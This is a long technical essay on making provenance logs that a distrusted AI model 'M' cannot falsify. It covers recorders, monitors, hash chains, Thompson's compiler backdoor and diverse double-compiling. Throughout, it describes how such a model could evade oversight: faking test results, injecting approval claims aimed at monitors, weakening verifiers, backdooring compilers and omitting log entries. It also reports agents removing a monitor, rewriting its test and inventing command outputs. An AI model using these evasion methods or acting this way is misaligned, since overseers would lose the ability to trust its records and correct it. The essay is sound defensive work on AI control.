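There is little reason to use an AI model as a witness. A short program can check a consistency proof and give the same answer every time, whereas a model could make mistakes or be manipulated into signing.

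Even then, M might have written the witnesses' software or have access to their keys, so *f* in the threshold formula should include every witness that M could influence. Seven witnesses with a threshold of five are safe against two dishonest ones, but that protection may be gone if M maintains the program that three of them run, or if three of them use one cloud account that M can enter.

Monitoring is harder without AI, since nobody wants to read thousands of records a day. A copy of M would be a poor monitor because it may overlook the same errors as M or share whatever motive M had for making them. METR had a milder version of this problem when GPT-5.6 Sol helped search transcripts from an incident it had taken part in.

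A model from another developer would probably be more independent, but not completely, because models learn from much of the same text and may accept the same false explanation. M could also put instructions to the monitor in a record, such as a note that a supervisor has already approved it.

A project can test this by giving the monitor a copy of the log with some false records added, including a few that look ordinary, and counting how many it finds. People should also check a random sample of the records it approved. If two AI monitors miss mostly the same false records, adding the second one helps very little.

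## Where must records be made so that the model cannot write them?

M should be able to cause the events in a provenance record but not write the record itself. When M writes and tests the grader, a separate recorder should observe and describe both steps. M can still do misleading things, but it can't choose how the record describes its actions.

The reference monitor, a computer security idea from the 1970s, is a component that checks every access to a protected resource. Nobody should be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it should be small enough for people to verify. A recorder needs the same properties. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also draws on an older design principle that systems which cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

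The difficulty is that no single place gives a recorder a full view of M's work.

### One file, five places to record it

The grader in record 3, answer_grader.py, passed through several systems on its way to the repository:

1. The serving platform generated M's reply, which contained the code and a request to save it.
2. The agent runtime read the reply and called the tool that saves files.
3. The operating system wrote the file to disk. When M asked for a test, it also started the program that ran the test.
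4. The repository server received the finished file and stored it.

Some projects add a supervisor, a separate program that starts the agent runtime and limits what it can do. That makes five places for a recorder:

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | What M must compromise to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results, in order | Actions inside the programs it starts, and anything it discards | The runtime or its log file |
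| Supervisor | When each session ran, and the files and connections it controlled | M's reasons, and work outside the session | The supervisor, or the account it runs under |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections, exit codes | The purpose of each action, and work on other machines | The kernel, or administrator rights on the machine |
| Tool or repository gateway | Each request that arrives, the account behind it and the exact file | Drafts, local test runs and results that M never uploads | The gateway, or another user's credentials |
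| Serving platform | Which model ran, and the exact text it received and wrote | Whether M's requests were carried out, and whether tool results were true | The serving platform |

Suppose the grader failed its test, but M had altered the runtime so that it replaced the test's output with "12 passed". The five records might then look like this:

```
Agent runtime      M saved answer_grader.py; test output: "12 passed"
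Supervisor         session 12 ran 13:55-14:20; changed answer_grader.py
Operating system   process 4127 wrote answer_grader.py;
                   process 4131 (test) ended with exit code 1
Repository         account agent-12 uploaded a file, digest c81f09d2...
Serving platform   M's reply contained the code;
                   the next message to M contained "12 passed"
```

An exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes, and any number other than 0 normally means failure. Only the operating system's record conflicts with the claim that the test passed. The serving platform accurately recorded the message to M, but the message was false.

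Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested nearly this case. They altered an agent runtime so that it changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the log received them. The runtime did this in 11 of 14 runs, and the other three had no failed results to change. A check of the exit codes flagged all 11 and none of 14 unaltered runs.

M could defeat this check by replacing the test program with one that always returns 0. A thorough operating-system record would still show that M's session had changed the test program, though someone would have to notice the change.

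### Inside the agent runtime

The runtime is the easiest place to make records, because it already handles every prompt, reply and tool result, but it is also where M can most easily falsify them. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the runtime. The best three had append-only logs, but the runtime wrote them. A language model did the reading for this audit, and a second model from another company agreed with it on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks.

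Agent Flight Recorder also depends on receiving events from the agent's software. It protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from its goals.

Runtimes can lose information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues found that 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records. Most of the missing calls had been sent with others in one reply, and most of the rest contained an argument that SWE-agent didn't accept. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had a second log outside SWE-agent.

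### Supervisors: nono and PunkGo

nono, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, uses a supervisor. Its parent process starts the agent as a child process and limits which files and connections the child can use. The operating system's kernel enforces these limits, and the child can't remove them. The parent stays outside the limits and keeps the record of the session, so the agent can't edit that record as long as its folder is off limits.

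The parent is still an ordinary program running under the user's account. If M had a second, unsandboxed session on the same account, that session could edit the record. A project could prevent this by running the supervisor under an account that no agent uses, or by sending its records to another machine immediately.

A supervisor added around an existing agent isn't automatically out of the agent's reach. NemoClaw is such a wrapper, and it shares the privilege problem that Pirch and colleagues found in all four agents. Adding a supervisor is still attractive because, as they point out, building security into an agent later is difficult and error-prone.

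PunkGo also runs as a separate process, which Zhang calls a kernel, though it is an ordinary program and not part of the operating system. Agents submit their actions to it, and it checks their permissions, adds an entry to its log and returns a receipt. Its interface has no command for editing or deleting entries.

However, PunkGo doesn't run commands. The agent runs a command and then submits the exit code along with digests of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the digests have the right format, but not that they match the actual input and output. If M ran the failing test and submitted exit code 0, PunkGo would preserve a false claim. Zhang acknowledges this and compares it to Certificate Transparency, whose logs can also contain false entries. A supervisor that started the test itself could record the real exit code.

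PunkGo also leaves no entry for actions it refuses. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, including five attempts to change protected system records. The log contained only the 15 permitted actions. Investigators would probably want to know about the refused attempts, since repeated attempts to change protected records would be a warning sign. Zhang chose this design partly because PunkGo gives each agent a limited budget for its actions, and says that logging refusals could be an option.

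### The operating system

Programs have to go through the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network, so a recorder in the kernel covers any program M writes, even if the agent runtime doesn't know about it. Linux has a built-in audit system for this, and a newer technology called eBPF lets administrators run small monitoring programs inside the kernel.

M would need administrator rights on the machine, or a flaw in the kernel, to falsify these observations. Changing them afterwards may be easier. Zhang notes that the Linux audit system writes plain text files that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace. The recorder should therefore send each entry elsewhere as soon as possible.

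Operating-system records give much less context. The audit system can show that process 4127 wrote answer_grader.py, but not which of M's requests led to the write or what M was trying to do. If M worked under Ana Ruiz's account, the record might not show whether M or Ana changed the file. Giving each agent session its own account, and recording which process started which, would distinguish M's changes from Ana's.

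### Gateways and the serving platform

A gateway is a server that every action of a certain kind must pass through, such as a repository server or a company's mail server. It usually runs on a different machine from the agent, so M can't edit the gateway's log just by controlling its own container.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical agent whose signed, hash-chained log lists three external emails. Every signature and link is valid, but the mail gateway delivered four emails. Because a person might have used the same account, the gateway's log can't show who sent the unlisted email. Zhao recommends sending important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and letting that component write its own record. The example suggests that agents and people should also have separate accounts on that component.

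The serving platform is the best place to record what M wrote. It would capture advice M gave in a chat even if a person later typed the code by hand. The other four places could attribute that contribution to the person or miss it.

If M belongs to an outside provider, the provider may also keep copies of model calls, which the research project can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and each was identical to the copy in their own log. But for two other agent runtimes, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. An AI company that runs its own model has no such outside copy, because it is both the provider and the user.

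### A hash chain compared with an outside log

Zhao cites an experiment from an earlier version of *Hearsay* in which a hash chain over an agent runtime's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the runtime flagged all 28.

Dai and colleagues used aider, an open-source coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 5 on fourteen programming tasks. They altered the part of aider that saves the conversation and added a hash chain over the saved record. In 14 runs, aider never saved the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a paragraph that the model hadn't written, claiming that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider computed it over records that were already false.

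For the outside log, a proxy between aider and the model recorded every request and reply. The researchers then compared the two logs in both directions:

- Text in the outside log but missing from aider's record revealed the 14 omitted replies.
- Text in aider's record that had never passed through the proxy revealed the 14 invented paragraphs.

Neither comparison flagged any of 28 unaltered aider records.

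In the first version of the setup, aider inherited the login for the outside log's database, so an altered aider could have added entries there too. No altered copy did, but the researchers repeated the experiment with separate database accounts and every network route blocked except the one through the proxy, and got the same results.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hash chain was bound to fail and the outside log faced only two simple faults, both chosen by the researchers. The tests used one agent runtime, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. The researchers altered the software themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would try to hide something. It also assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest.

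The researchers' later tests were harder. In 84 runs with GPT-5.5 and three agent runtimes, they fixed the comparison rules before any records existed. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In another set, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations, but they also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when the rules included only the exceptions named in advance. Adding more exceptions reduced the 37 to one, but the researchers wrote some of these after reading those records, so the result from the 84 runs is more convincing.

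They also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add 100 false passages that the checks would miss. The checks caught all 65 passages with new wording. The other 35 repeated text already in the record, and all passed because the check only tested whether the text had ever gone through the proxy. M could exploit this by repeating a real "all tests passed" message after a later test had failed. The researchers repaired the rule after the first 50 attempts, and the repaired version caught all 50 in the second round, even though the attacker knew about the repair.

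Reading a record carefully was much less effective. In a separate test with 115 altered records, two AI models detected about half of the alterations. A third model detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. A panel of twenty people voting by majority detected 37%.

### Protecting records on the way to storage

M could still interfere with an accurate observation before it reaches safe storage. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that favours recording an event when it happens over reconstructing the record at the end of a task. Waiting until the end would give M the whole session to interfere.

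An append-only interface can enforce the log's rule as records arrive. Dai and colleagues gave their recorders database accounts that could only insert rows, and the database refused changes to existing rows. The database's owner could still turn this protection off. An account that can insert rows can also insert false ones. Each recorder therefore needs its own account, and the database should reject any entry a recorder submits in another's name.

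One-way transfer protects records that have already left M's machine. A data diode is a network link whose hardware carries data in only one direction, often because the sending side has a light source and no light sensor. An intruder on the sending side can add records but can't read, change or delete anything on the other side. The sender can't receive a receipt or an inclusion proof, so it can't detect lost records. Numbering the records lets the receiver detect gaps, and sending each record twice makes gaps less likely.

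How well write-once storage protects records depends on who can lift the retention lock. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, has two kinds of lock. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked file. In compliance mode, even the account's most powerful user can't delete it or shorten the lock, but closing the account still destroys the files. M should therefore have no credentials for the account that holds the records. The lock also has to last as long as the records are needed. Zhang notes that the EU AI Act requires at least six months of log retention for high-risk systems, but researchers may reuse a dataset for years.

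The people who manage M's machines should not also manage the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites two security controls from the US standards agency NIST, one for dividing duties between people and one for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. With AI agents, this separation can fail in a new way, because two administrators with separate accounts may both use M as an assistant, which could give M access to both accounts.

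### Trusted hardware

Processor features such as Intel's SGX and TDX can run a program in an area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't normally read or change. The processor can also sign a digest of the program it loaded, so outsiders can check that the expected recorder is running. Zhang plans to run PunkGo this way to protect it from people with administrator rights.

The hardware can protect the recorder's code and signing key, but it can't ensure that the recorder's inputs are true. An administrator could withhold events from the recorder or switch it off. They might also restore an old copy of its log, unless the recorder has a counter that nobody can turn back. Researchers have also bypassed the hardware's protection. For example, the Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted SGX's secret keys, including the keys that sign statements about the loaded program.

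*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun and colleagues, 2007) proposes a much smaller trusted component that only keeps numbered lists. The computer around it can add an entry, which receives the next number, but can't replace an earlier one. When someone requests an entry, the component signs its answer and includes a fresh random value that the requester supplied, so the computer can't reuse an old answer. This prevents a split view, in which the computer shows different readers different versions of the same list.

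This also helps groups of computers reach agreement when some of them may be dishonest. According to Zhang, a standard agreement protocol normally tolerates dishonesty in up to about a third of the computers. With this component, it tolerates dishonesty in up to about half and runs only about 4% slower.

### Time and storage

Recording usually adds little time compared with the seconds or minutes a model may spend on a task. Published measurements exist for two systems besides PunkGo. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a gateway that checks and records agents' actions, and *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a software library for tamper-evident records.

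| System | What the developers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | Median time to process and record one action | 0.7 ms for reading, about 1.3 ms for other actions |
| *Proof of Execution* | Time added to each action | About 2.7 ms |
| *AuditWeave* | Events recorded per second on one processor core | About 44,600, or 0.02 ms each |

The developers report all these figures themselves, and they used different machines and tasks, so the figures don't show which system is fastest. Each test also ran on a single machine, and sending records to another machine or waiting for witnesses would add time.

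Relative figures for this overhead can mislead. *AuditWeave* reports that its protection multiplies the overhead of recording by 93, but that overhead was tiny to begin with. In *Proof of Execution*, the overhead was 65.9% for a minimal task and 4.4% for batches of concurrent tasks. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites a study which found that the overhead of capturing records was fixed for each machine rather than proportional to the work.

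PunkGo could record about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. It became much slower as its log grew, because its current code reloads every digest whenever it adds an entry. Zhang tried to test it with 100,000 entries but found this impractical.

Storage can be a bigger problem. Dai and colleagues estimate that an outside log needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it is used to check. Their own log took 2.78 times as much space as the records, because two of the agent runtimes rewrote their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each version. *Proof of Execution* warns that storing the text that agents read could take ten to a hundred times as much space as the basic events.

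A recorder at the serving platform can also store the same text many times, because many runtimes resend the whole conversation with each request. If every turn adds 10 KB, a conversation of 100 turns contains about 1 MB of text. Storing all 100 requests in full would take:

```
10 KB × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 50,500 KB, or about 50 MB
```

The recorder can avoid most of this by storing each new piece of text once and identifying repeated text by its digest.

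### Privacy and missing context

A full record of M's work may contain passwords, personal data and unpublished research. Pirch and colleagues note that sensitive data can appear in an agent's intermediate messages even when the user never sees them. Copying all of this to an outside log creates another place it could leak from. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed for the planned checks, with limits on access and storage time. Choosing those fields is harder when investigating a distrusted model, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

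Retention locks can also conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data. Zhang suggests encrypting entries with a separate key for each person and destroying the key when that person's data must be erased. The log's digests would still match because they cover the encrypted text. PunkGo doesn't have this kind of encryption yet. Like the salts in a secret log, the keys would have to be kept out of M's reach.

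Records made in several places can supply some of the context missing from each, but only if investigators can match them. The supervisor could give M's session a random identifier, and the serving platform, operating system and repository server could include it in their entries. Investigators could then follow the grader from M's reply to process 4127 to the uploaded file. M must not be able to choose the identifier, because it could use one from Ana Ruiz's session to make its work look like hers.

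## What if the model wrote or runs the logging software?

A recorder can run on a machine that M cannot reach and still contain code that M wrote. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Pichai wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026 and that engineers approved it.

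Neither figure shows who wrote the companies' logging software, and Anthropic notes that its method of attributing lines of code has gaps. But AI models write some of the programs that run them. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code.

M might also operate the recorder. If its job was to keep the logging machine from running out of disk space, it could add a setting that discards "routine" messages, and records would then go missing without any change to the code.

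### Bad recorders and bad verifiers

A flaw in the recorder does more lasting damage than a flaw in the verifier, the program that checks signatures and proofs. If the recorder falsely writes "Human" in record 6, every later proof will confirm that the entry is unchanged. Replacing the recorder won't reveal the true maker, so investigators would need a separate record of the same event, such as one kept by the serving platform.

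If the verifier accepts forged proofs, the project can write a new verifier and recheck the whole log, because the records and old checkpoints still exist. Before then, people may have relied on altered records, and a witness running the bad verifier may have countersigned a rewritten log. The verifier should have read-only access, because otherwise it could also destroy the records it checks.

### Thompson's attack

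Reading the source code of these programs may not be enough. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained how a program can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version of it compiled the next. Thompson built up the attack in three stages:

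1. He showed a program that reproduces its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material along with it.
2. He showed that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. To make the C compiler accept `\v` as the vertical tab character, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The next version of the source can simply use `\v`, because the compiled compiler already contains the number.
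3. He added two rules to the compiler. One inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program, so that a password he knew would always work. The other inserted both rules whenever it compiled a new compiler.

After compiling this version once, he could delete both rules from the source. The compiled compiler would put them back into every later version.

Suppose M maintains the compiler that a project uses for its recorder and verifier. M could make the compiler insert a rule into the recorder that changes the maker from "M" to "Human" for certain files, and a rule into the verifier that accepts any proof containing a certain value. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source code of either program, and the recorder would sign the false records with its real key.

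Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have used other programs that handle code, such as an assembler, or even the microcode inside a processor. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They altered one copy of strip among the ready-made programs used to build NixOS, a version of Linux. That copy infected each new copy of strip, even though the new copies were built from clean source, and it could also infect other programs. The added code did nothing harmful during builds, to avoid making tests fail.

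Malka and colleagues also note that few implementations of Thompson's attack have been documented. It would usually be easier for M to hide a flaw in the source and hope that nobody reads it closely. Thompson's attack becomes attractive only if people review the source well.

### A verifier short enough to read

Certificate Transparency's rules are public, so a person who has never seen M's code can write a verifier from them. This Python function checks an inclusion proof according to RFC 9162:

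```
from hashlib import sha256

def included(record, index, size, proof, root):
    if not 0 <= index < size:
        return False
    r = sha256(b"\x00" + record).digest()
    last = size - 1
    for p in proof:
        if last == 0:
            return False
        if index % 2 == 1 or index == last:
            r = sha256(b"\x01" + p + r).digest()
            while index % 2 == 0 and index != 0:
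                index, last = index // 2, last // 2
        else:
            r = sha256(b"\x01" + r + p).digest()
        index, last = index // 2, last // 2
    return last == 0 and r == root
```

Record 3 in the seven-record log has index 2, because counting starts at zero, and its proof is h4, n12 and n567. The function combines them in the same order as the hand calculation.

Even code this short needs careful reading. If M changed the end of the last line to `r[:4] == root[:4]`, the code would compare only the first four bytes. Every genuine proof would still pass, and a randomly damaged one would pass only about once in four billion times, so ordinary tests would not reveal the change. But M could then change the maker in record 3 and try different values for the last digest in the proof until the first four bytes matched. This would take about four billion attempts, which an ordinary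 laptop could make in under an hour.

A reviewer who understands the function still has to trust the Python interpreter, the SHA-256 library, the operating system and the processor. The verifier must also check the checkpoint's signature, which takes far more code than the function above. Most projects should use an established library for this check.

### Several verifiers that must agree

A project can run verifiers written by different people in different languages and investigate whenever they disagree. A second verifier that compared all 32 bytes would reject M's forged proof and expose the flaw in the first. The project should accept a proof only if every verifier does, since a majority vote would fail if M had written two of the three verifiers.

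Programs written separately can still share mistakes. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. One possible reason is that some parts of a specification are hard for everyone.

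Deliberate backdoors are less worrying, because two independent programmers are very unlikely to add the same one by coincidence. M could still exploit a mistake that all the verifiers shared. The project therefore has to trust the specification and know that M did not influence every version.

This method is harder to use for recorders. Two verifiers should give the same yes or no for the same proof, but two accurate recorders may list different times or put events in a different order. Someone has to decide which differences are harmless, and M could hide a false entry among the differences they accept.

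### Reproducible builds

Reviewing the recorder's source code helps only if the running program was built from that code. A build is reproducible if the same source and build environment always produce an identical program, bit for bit, as heise online's *Debian 14* explains. If the recorder's build is reproducible, several people can build it on their own machines and compare their digests with the installed copy's. If M had tampered with the official build machine, the digests would differ.

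Reproducible builds are now practical for a lot of software. Bitcoin Core's developers made it reproducible in 2011 so that people could check that nobody had altered the program to steal bitcoins, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). Debian, a major version of Linux, now keeps new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that stop being reproducible, out of the testing version that leads to its next release, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that more than 98% of packages were reproduced for each type of processor.

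Reproducible builds don't stop Thompson's attack, though. If everyone uses the same infected compiler, they will all get the same infected recorder, and the digests will match. Relying on the recorder therefore still means trusting the build tools as well as the source.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method tests whether a compiler really corresponds to its source. It requires a second compiler that the tester has good reason to trust, and the source of both the compiler in use and its "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced it. The parent is often just an older version. The test has three steps:

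```
stage1 = compile(parent's source, using the trusted compiler)
stage2 = compile(source of the compiler in use, using stage1)
pass if stage2 is identical to the compiler in use
```

The machine code of stage1 will almost certainly differ from that of the original parent, because a different compiler produced it. But both came from the same source, so they should produce identical output from identical input. If the compiler in use contains Thompson's two rules, stage2 won't contain them, and the files will differ.

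The result depends on several assumptions:

- The trusted compiler, the machines and the comparison tool must not contain anything malicious that affects this test. The trusted compiler can be slow and may even have bugs that don't matter here.
- The trusted compiler must support every language feature in the parent's source.
- The compiler that the parent's source defines must produce the same output every time it receives the same input.

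Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. A deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler failed the test and the correct version passed. GCC, a large and widely used compiler, gave a mismatch at first, but the cause was innocent: its build process had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two different compilers. Wheeler took a long time to find the cause, but the files were identical after he corrected the build.

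A compiler can pass the test and still be unsafe, because its source could contain a backdoor. Someone still has to review the source, including old versions. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds malicious code to one version and removes it from the next. The compiled program can keep the backdoor, and people who read only the latest source will miss it. He recommends testing every release before using it to compile anything. This seems especially important if agents change the build tools every day.

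The method can also cover tools such as `strip` if the tester treats them as part of the compiler. The tester should copy the installed program directly from the disk while the machine is off, because a compromised operating system could run one file and show the tester another.

Wheeler argues that the defender has the advantage, because an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose for the test. This argument is weaker against a model that helps maintain many compilers. A good choice would be a compiler published before M existed and stored offline since then. If it is too old to compile current source directly, the tester would have to work forward through several intermediate versions. M should not run the test or report its result.

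### Proving the code correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets a specification. Unlike testing, it can cover every possible input. For a routine that adds a record to the log, the specification could be:

```
size after = size before + 1
records 1 to (size before) are unchanged
the last record is the one the recorder submitted
```

For the inclusion check, the theorem could be that if the function accepts a record, the log with the given root contains that record at the given position, unless someone has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The four-byte comparison would make this theorem false, so nobody could prove it.

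M could even write the proof, because a proof checker goes through every step and rejects invalid ones. That is why Lu and colleagues could let agents write their whole proof. But people have to read the theorem itself. If the specification required only that existing records stay unchanged, a routine that discarded every new record would satisfy it.

The project also has to trust the proof checker and the hardware. It usually has to trust the compiler too, because most such proofs are about source code. The proof covers only how the routine stores a record, so it would still hold if another part of the recorder had given the routine the wrong maker.

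### Can another AI model review the code?

At Anthropic, Claude already reviews proposed code changes before they merge. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, because skilled engineers had written the code and missed those bugs. But the test did not measure how well the reviewer finds backdoors that a capable model has tried to hide.

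Using a different model to review the code should help, but it's unclear how much. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of backdoors. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. If half of each reviewer's misses came from a shared blind spot, both would miss at least 5%, so the second reviewer would catch at most half of what the first missed. These numbers are invented, and the real overlap probably depends on the models and the type of flaw.

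As with AI monitors, a reviewer model from another company is not fully independent. It may have learned from M directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, an early version of Opus 4.8 learned from Sonnet 5's training data. Before relying on the reviewer, the project should check its lineage.

A project can measure the overlap by planting flaws like the four-byte comparison, as it would plant false records to test a monitor. It can also remove comments before the review so that M can't use them to explain a flaw away. It is probably safest to let an AI reviewer block a change to the logging software but never approve one, because people can check an objection by reading the lines in question, but an approval gives them nothing specific to check.

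### Who may change the recorder?

None of these checks helps if M can install a different recorder afterwards. While doing ordinary engineering work, OpenAI's Astra agent removed a monitor and rewrote the test that required it.

Two people should therefore approve every change to a recorder, including changes to its settings. Both should read the change itself, not M's summary. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and busy reviewers may approve changes without much thought. This is a good reason to keep the recorder small and change it rarely.

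No agent should have credentials for the account that runs the log or for the system that installs new versions of the recorder. An agent that controlled the installation system could replace the recorder without logging in to the account. M could still suggest a fix, but a person would have to review and install it. This slows maintenance, and someone may have to get up at night when the recorder crashes.

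The project should also record each new version of the recorder in another log, since a corrupted recorder could leave out its own installation. Suppose the invented project replaced its recorder after record 7:

```
recorder 1.3   digest 4f7a...   approved by Ruiz and Okafor   before record 1
recorder 1.4   digest b02c...   approved by Ruiz and Okafor   after record 7
```

If investigators later found a backdoor that exists only in version 1.4, they would know that it could have affected records 8, 9 and 10, but not the writing of the first seven. Without this second log, they might have to doubt all ten.

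M could try to alter the second log too, so different people should run it on systems that M cannot reach. The second log may need only a few entries a month, so two people could check them by hand and keep a printed copy.

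## What can an intact log leave out or get wrong?

A log can pass every check of its digests, signatures and checkpoints and still mislead investigators if it omits an event or records one falsely. This can happen without an attacker. Until August 2025, the audit records of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, lacked data about some of the files it had read to answer users' questions, according to Tony Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that nobody reported direct harm, but the gap made unauthorised access harder to detect.

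### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that checking a model's own log can't rule out missing entries. Suppose the invented project claims that a person reviewed every script M wrote. In one possible history, M wrote only the grader, and a person reviewed it. In another, M also wrote filter.py, nobody reviewed it, and M kept it out of the log. The argument has five steps:

1. M can leave an action out of the records it submits.
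2. If it does, it submits exactly the entries it would have submitted had the action never happened. The digests, signatures and checkpoints are the same too, because they cover only submitted entries.
3. A check that reads only the entries and checkpoints gets the same input in both histories, so it must give the same verdict.
4. The project's claim is true in the history with only the grader and false in the one with filter.py, so either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.
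5. A check that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

Longer digests, more witnesses and more frequent checkpoints don't affect any of these steps. The hash chain in Dai and colleagues' experiment detected none of the omissions for the same reason.

The claim that every script M wrote was reviewed can be much easier to refute than to support. If a reliable record shows that M wrote a script, and the complete list of reviews has no entry for it, the claim is false whatever else the log contains. Supporting the claim requires a record that would have shown any unreviewed script, such as the log of a server that every script must pass through. Such a log is enough only if M could not bypass the server.

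A missing review counts as evidence against M only if the list of reviews is complete. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an authorisation server loses an hour of its log during a storage migration, and there is no record of approval for an email from that hour. The correct verdict on that email is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed.

Zhao also assumes that an agent may omit actions but never records one that didn't happen. OpenAI's agents, however, put invented command outputs into their transcripts. Without the assumption, good conduct is no easier to prove, and a log entry becomes weaker evidence against a claim of good conduct. If M can write to the log, it might have invented the entry, perhaps to blame another model, so the refuting entry should come from a recorder M can't influence.

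The five steps also work for records that were false from the start, because the log would be identical if those records were true.

### Complete for which channel?

No recorder can show that it captured everything M did, but it may be able to show that it captured everything that passed through a particular channel. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with this aim, for investigating groups of AI agents that may have tried to defeat the investigation. The design places recorders at five points: calls to a model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and tasks delegated from one agent to another.

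Each recorder numbers the events in its channel. If someone deletes tool call 213, the log jumps from 212 to 214, and the gap can raise an alarm as soon as 214 arrives. By contrast, Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that Agent Flight Recorder's log alone can't reveal an event suppressed within a batch.

Sequence numbers help only if each event gets one before anyone can leave it out. A dishonest recorder could ignore a tool call and give its number, 213, to the next one, leaving no gap. Sardianos and colleagues don't think a single organisation can solve this. Their design compares records from several organisations, such as the model's provider and the company that uses it, to find contradictions.

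Before the agents start work, the project also signs and publishes a list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't. For the invented project, the list might read:

```
Recorded:      M's replies in agent sessions
               M's tool calls
               files arriving at the repository
Not recorded:  files written by programs that M starts
               chats with M in a web browser
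```

If investigators later find no record of a chat, they can see from the list that the project never recorded chats, so they needn't suspect that someone deleted the record.

The invented log's numbers don't reveal that filter.py has no record, because the log issues a number only when someone writes a record. If the repository server had numbered files on arrival, it would have issued eleven numbers, and investigators could have seen that one had no record. The tool-call numbers would be less reliable, because M might have started a test program that wrote filter.py as a side effect. The channel would then hold a complete list of M's tool calls, including "run tests", with no mention of filter.py.

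*HANSARD* describes an architecture that nobody has built, and Sardianos and colleagues say its cost at production scale is unknown. They also warn that an action taken through an unrecorded channel leaves no gap in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls on trusted hardware. This would make the gateway harder to bypass, but M could still act through a route that avoids it.

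### What counts as derived from M's work?

Even a log of every channel wouldn't settle which human work depends on M, because people would still need a rule for what to list as an input.

Suppose M suggests a ten-line function in a chat, and Ana Ruiz types it into the backup script in record 9. The repository records her upload, and a tool like Git AI would count the lines as hers. But any flaw that M hid in the function is now in her script. "Derived from" should therefore depend on where the content came from, regardless of who typed it, and record 9 should list the chat as an input. Very short passages need an exception, since many programmers would write the same line to open a file.

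Paraphrasing can hide a dataset's source without removing the source's influence. Suppose T, the model everyone still trusts, rewrites M's test prompts in new words. If M had picked only questions that a certain model answers well, T's version would favour that model too. Because T's version keeps M's selection of questions, it should count as derived from M's dataset even if none of M's sentences survive, unlike a set that T wrote from the project's specification without being given M's prompts. The serving platform can distinguish these cases if it kept T's input.

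Investigators could also run T again without M's prompts and see whether it produces a similar set. Sardianos and colleagues accept only this kind of test, called an ablation, as evidence of cause. They use similarity in wording or meaning only to decide which links to test. A faithful rerun needs the same version of T, its original settings and the results of its tool calls, so it may be impossible if T's provider updates T without notice.

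An ablation can also miss M's influence if M repeats itself. Suppose two copies of M each suggest the same faulty rule for choosing prompts, and T adopts it. Removing either suggestion changes nothing, because T still receives the other. Sardianos and colleagues call this tactic attribution laundering, and measure it with:

```
ρ = (v(all agents) - sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents)
```

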